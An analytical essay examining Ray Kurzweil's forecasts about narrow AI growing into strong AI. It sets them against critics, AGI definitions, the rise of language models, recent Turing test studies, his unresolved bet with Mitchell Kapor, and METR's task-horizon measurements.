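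Kurzweil's two terms have no place for the ChatGPT of 2023, which did far too many things to be narrow AI but didn't do them well enough to be strong AI. He could fairly reply that he was naming two extremes and never denied that there was something in between. But people who have only these two terms will be tempted to classify such a system as one or the other, and they'll then argue about whether it is "really" AGI even though they mostly agree about what it can do.

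The grid also has a weakness, which is that two systems in the same box could have quite different failings. To reach a given level in the general column, a system has to perform at that level on most cognitive tasks, but it may be much better or worse at the rest.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and many co-authors, including Marcus, tried to make those failings visible in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult, meaning both breadth and skill. Using a well-educated adult as the standard is very close to what Kurzweil told Marcus.

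To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model that psychologists built from decades of human test results. They divide cognition into ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and visual processing, and each counts for 10% of the total score. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%.

The total is less informative than the breakdown. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be severely impaired by something like amnesia. So a score of 57% doesn't mean that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI, and the abilities are weighted equally more for convenience than because they were found to matter equally.

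The zero is awkward for Kurzweil because he had counted exact memory among the advantages machines would have when they reached human level. GPT-5 ran on computers with near-perfect storage, but the model didn't automatically learn from the previous week's work, as an employee would. Engineers can attach a searchable record of past conversations, which may be good enough for many jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such workarounds as compensating for the missing ability, so attaching one wouldn't by itself earn points.

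A theory of human abilities may also be the wrong standard for machines, because psychologists based its categories on which skills go together in people, and a machine's skills may go together differently. But Kurzweil can't easily object on those grounds, since he too defined his goal as the full range of human intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues divide that range into ten parts and provide a way to score them, which Kurzweil never did.

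## Whether narrow AI grows into strong AI

Kurzweil expected engineers to reach strong AI by building on narrow AI rather than starting afresh. In his 2002 reply, he called strong AI "not a separate endeavor" from narrow AI. In 2005 he wrote that narrow AI "will continue to become less narrow", meaning that programs would cover wider areas and handle them more flexibly. This claim is independent of his predicted date. Machines could match people by 2029 through an entirely new approach, or narrow AI could broaden step by step and take another century to do so.

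### How the broadening was supposed to happen

Part of Kurzweil's explanation is ordinary engineering, in which people refine existing methods, invent new ones and combine several in one system. His own speech-recognition team built several recognizers, some using linguists' rules and others learning from recordings. The team then wrote an "expert manager", a program that learned how reliable each recognizer was and how to combine their results. Kurzweil thinks the brain works similarly, with hundreds of specialized regions that would each fall well short of human intelligence on their own.

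Kurzweil expected the most help to come from the brain itself. Researchers would scan it, model each region, work out the principles and add them to the toolkit they already used for narrow AI. As AI Impacts explains, this was another extrapolation. Kurzweil wrote that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, that databases of scans and models were growing about as fast, and that good models follow soon after good data becomes available. He concluded that detailed models of every region would exist by the late 2020s, partly because tiny robots would by then be scanning the brain from inside its blood vessels.

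Neuroscientists and AI researchers objected to this forecast, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. One objection, which Proulx attributes to the computer scientist Drew McDermott, is that people could copy a whole brain into a computer and still not understand intelligence. That would seriously weaken Kurzweil's claim that narrow AI grows into strong AI, even if it didn't affect his predicted date. A working copy of a brain might well be strong AI, but almost none of it would come from narrow AI such as fraud detectors and chess programs. Kurzweil expects engineers to add the principles of intelligence to narrow AI, so his claim depends on people understanding those principles.

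Brain scanning has gone more slowly than Kurzweil hoped. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram is not a working model of a brain.

### Monkeys, trees and piles

Goertzel wanted to build general AI as much as Kurzweil did, but in 2007 he thought the history of the field counted against the claim that narrow AI grows into strong AI. He said people in the 1960s would have expected a program like Deep Blue to be a big step toward a machine that could really think, but it wasn't. He didn't consider narrow programs steps toward general AI, though they had produced "useful tools and insights".

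Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, lists the idea that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum as the first of four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI. She takes the point from Dreyfus, who called it the first-step fallacy. On this view, any improvement in AI, however trivial, counts as progress toward general intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress toward landing on the moon. Dreyfus thought common sense was the missing element. Mitchell gives the example of 1980s expert systems, which failed in unfamiliar situations because their rules left out knowledge that the experts who wrote them used without realizing it.

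Loukides and Lorica raise a different objection in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, arguing that the integration between abilities makes intelligence general. A self-driving car already combines pattern recognition, reasoning, planning and memory, but nobody expects it to lay out a garden. If its makers added a program that recommends restaurants and another that plays chess, they would still have only "a pile of narrow intelligences".

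Kurzweil could answer that the brain is also made up of specialized regions, but those regions have to be integrated, and his expert manager shows how far he was from being able to integrate specialized programs. The recognizers it managed all did the same job, so it could check each one against the same transcript. A chess program and a program that reads Pap smears have no such common standard.

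None of these critics proves that narrow AI cannot broaden into strong AI. The monkey example illustrates bad evidence of progress, but some early steps do lead to the goal, as the Wright brothers' glider led to powered flight. One way to tell whether narrow AI is such a step is to wait for a more general system and see what its builders used.

### What the language models came from

The systems that came closest to generality, large language models, came from training neural networks to predict text rather than from joining narrow programs together. Each network starts with billions of adjustable numbers set at random. During training, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The training program then adjusts the numbers to make the word that actually came next more probable, and repeats this across trillions of words. Almost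 any knowledge can help with this seemingly narrow task. Knowing French helps to predict the end of a French translation, and being able to add helps to predict the last line of a sum. Developers then train the model further by rewarding answers that people prefer and solutions that a computer can check.

Some of the AI methods Kurzweil described in 2005 were forerunners of today's language models. They include neural networks and statistical models that learned which sounds tend to follow which. He also describes a translation system by Franz Josef Och that learned from millions of words of paired text, without grammar rules written by linguists. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced a network design called the transformer and tested it mainly on translation. Most language models now use that design, and they can do thousands of different tasks.

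But the programs themselves mostly didn't grow into broader ones. Language models didn't develop from airport schedulers, and Deep Blue contributed nothing to them. The programs that did broaden were still limited. Loukides and Lorica doubted that the software of AlphaGo, which beat a champion at Go, could master chess, though they thought its general approach probably could. DeepMind showed in 2017 that they were right about the approach when AlphaZero taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but AlphaZero still only played board games.

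The continuity claim is therefore right about methods and mostly wrong about applications. This means Kurzweil and Goertzel disagree less than they seem to, since Goertzel had granted that narrow AI produced useful tools. One of Mitchell's examples is weaker than the others. Alongside Deep Blue and IBM's quiz-playing Watson, she cites GPT-3, which people had called a "step toward general intelligence". GPT-3 was an early large language model whose successors are the general-purpose systems of 2026, so it looks much more like a real first step than the other two do.

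The integration that Loukides and Lorica asked for came about in an order that neither they nor Kurzweil described. Training first produced a general model with many abilities, and engineers then connected it to narrow programs, such as calculators and search engines, which it calls as needed.

Kurzweil was most wrong about the need to understand the brain. He thought that convincing conversation would require "fully mastering the principles of human intelligence", but language models converse well and their developers have not mastered those principles. The models may have absorbed the principles from text without anyone having to understand them. If so, reverse-engineering the brain was unnecessary, though Kurzweil had called its insights the most important addition to the toolkit.

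Goertzel's alternative was closer in one respect to how language models learn. In 2007, Proulx reports, he suggested putting talking parrots into the online world Second Life, where they would learn language from thousands of people. He thought this might work sooner than copying a brain. Language models also learn from a huge number of people instead of from brain scans, though mostly from written text.

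### The six signs

Kurzweil's cartoon offers a more concrete test. Six signs were still on the wall in 1999, and in 2005 he expected some to come down within a few years.

Driving a car is now mostly within AI's abilities, at least on city streets. By the end of 2024, Waymo was carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Progress was slower than many people had expected. Mitchell cites a 2016 forecast of 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020. Waymo's cars also keep to areas the company has mapped in detail, whereas someone who learned to drive in Phoenix can usually manage in Boston.

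Machines are further behind at cleaning houses. Kurzweil wrongly expected in 2005 that people would probably consider this within machines' abilities in ten years. The robot maker 1X began taking orders in October 2025 for a $20,000 household robot, with deliveries due to start in 2026. For chores the robot hadn't learned, a company employee could control it remotely.

Common sense is the hardest sign to judge. Kurzweil looked to Cyc, a project that had been coding everyday facts by hand since 1984 and aimed to reach 100 million of them by 2007. Language models picked up most of their common sense from text. They can easily work out that the man with the burnt hamburger didn't eat it, without anyone preparing a file on restaurants first. But their lapses can be odd. In May 2024, Google's AI search summaries suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off, which most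 people would know not to do without being told.

The three language signs matter most, because Kurzweil tied the start of strong AI to them. He had ranked translation among the last tasks in which machines would compete with people. By 2021, Mitchell was listing it among the things that had turned out to be relatively easy for machines. Speech translation became an ordinary consumer feature when Apple added it to its earphones in September 2025, though it is adequate only for uses such as tourism, not for court proceedings.

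Writing a competent movie review has also become easy for AI, although for a well-known film a model may just be reworking what critics have already said. Models can work from the film itself too. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini model a 44-minute silent film by Buster Keaton, and the model answered questions about the plot and small details. Kurzweil didn't specify how good the review had to be, so a demanding critic can keep claiming that only a human can review a movie.

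A press conference also requires live speech. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested spoken dialogue, and its human judges could still usually tell people from machines. They classified about 73% of the dialogues correctly, and about 84% of those between a person and a machine. However, a spokesman who sounds like a machine could still answer well and hold a press conference. The harder part may be that reporters expect the speaker to be accountable for the answers, which depends more on authority than on language.

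On an ordinary reading, AI can now do, or nearly do, the language tasks on the signs, but it still can't clean a house. Kurzweil wrote that the signs coming down would mean "Turing-level machines", and people have now tested that claim directly.

### Turing tests with language models

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes the best-known of these experiments, whose results were first released in 2025. Each judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then had to decide which was the person. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays research participants. They took turns as judge and as the human witness, and played 1,023 games that counted.

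If judges could not tell a machine from a person, they would pick it as the human in about half of its games. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73% of its games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56% when the models had instructions to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. When the models had only a brief instruction to convince the judge they were human, judges picked GPT-4.5 in 36% of its games and LLaMa in 38%.

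The five-minute conversations were short, with a median of eight messages, so Jones and Bergen ran another experiment with 205 people and a fixed fifteen minutes. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so they replaced it with GPT-5, which won 59% of its games. LLaMa again won 56%.

Kurzweil said that no simple trick would pass the test, and the instructions about slang look rather like one. Jones and Bergen reply that a trick can't be the whole explanation, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person to win. That's a fair point about older tricks, since ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won only 23% of its games in the first experiment and 17% in the longer one.

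ELIZA's result also shows a problem with the test. GPT-4o is far more capable, but with the brief instruction it did no better, winning 21% of games. Some judges picked ELIZA because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. Most didn't try to find out how intelligent the witnesses were. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and not knowing something could count in a witness's favor. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. He also suggests that the models needed the instructions because they are better at seeming human than at working out how to do it.

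*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model also passed the Turing test in Finnish. For the online experiment, held in May 2026, 66 people registered, and each acted as judge and witness at the same time. Judges had to ask at least three questions before giving a final verdict. The design is less demanding than Jones and Bergen's, but Finnish has only about five million speakers, so the model had much less text to learn from than in English.

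### The bet with Kapor

None of these experiments settles Kurzweil's bet with Kapor, which has much more demanding rules. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) requires three judges, each of whom interviews the computer and three people by text for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

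Even a machine exactly as convincing as the three people would fail the ranking condition about half the time, because it has to finish in the top two and, leaving ties aside, would be equally likely to finish in any of the four places. Kurzweil has some protection, because a session includes at least three trials and he can call for sessions before the final one in 2029 if he finds the money. The general rules don't set how many trials the computer has to pass. They leave the details to a committee with one member for each side and a third in between.

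Another clause requires the judges and the human candidates to be people whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, and its examples of enhancement include "the use of an external computer". Presumably this means that they can't get help during the test. Read literally, it would now exclude anyone who uses a computer, which would make candidates very hard to find.

Kurzweil hasn't been quick to declare that AI has passed the Turing test. In 2014 the organizers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed by posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, whose age and imperfect English excused many mistakes. Kurzweil thought the chatbot performed poorly and posted his own conversation with it, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

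The bet was still open in April 2026, when *Bet 1* listed no winner. The $20,000 will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the question to users of the forecasting site Metaculus, and in October 2025 they gave Kurzweil an 85% chance. That seems reasonable only if someone stages the trials, since no machine can pass without them.

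### AGI still to come

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tests them on tasks that are closer to everyday work than conversation is. Most of the tasks are in software, and METR records how long each would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. In March 2025 METR found that the best model's horizon was about an hour and that the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Later models have gone well beyond an hour. A model's horizon can grow without its range of skills widening, though, and developers can most easily train models to do work with checkable answers.

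Several people who have spent their careers on AGI still place it in the future. Mitchell quotes Legg's 2008 prediction that human-level AI "will be passed in the mid-2020s", but in 2023 Legg gave AGI only about an even chance of arriving by 2028. Kurzweil hasn't changed his date. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him saying "we really won't be convinced in 2026", though he thinks 2027 or 2028 is possible. In 2005 he predicted that skeptics would seize on any remaining difference between people and machines. He is now waiting for those differences to disappear himself, even though machines can already do nearly all the tasks he chose as markers of progress.

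Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, also thinks AGI is still to come. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which sounds like Kurzweil's strong AI. But he has also proposed testing whether a machine trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Almost no educated adult could pass that test, so a machine could do everything Kurzweil asked for in his email to Marcus and still fail it.
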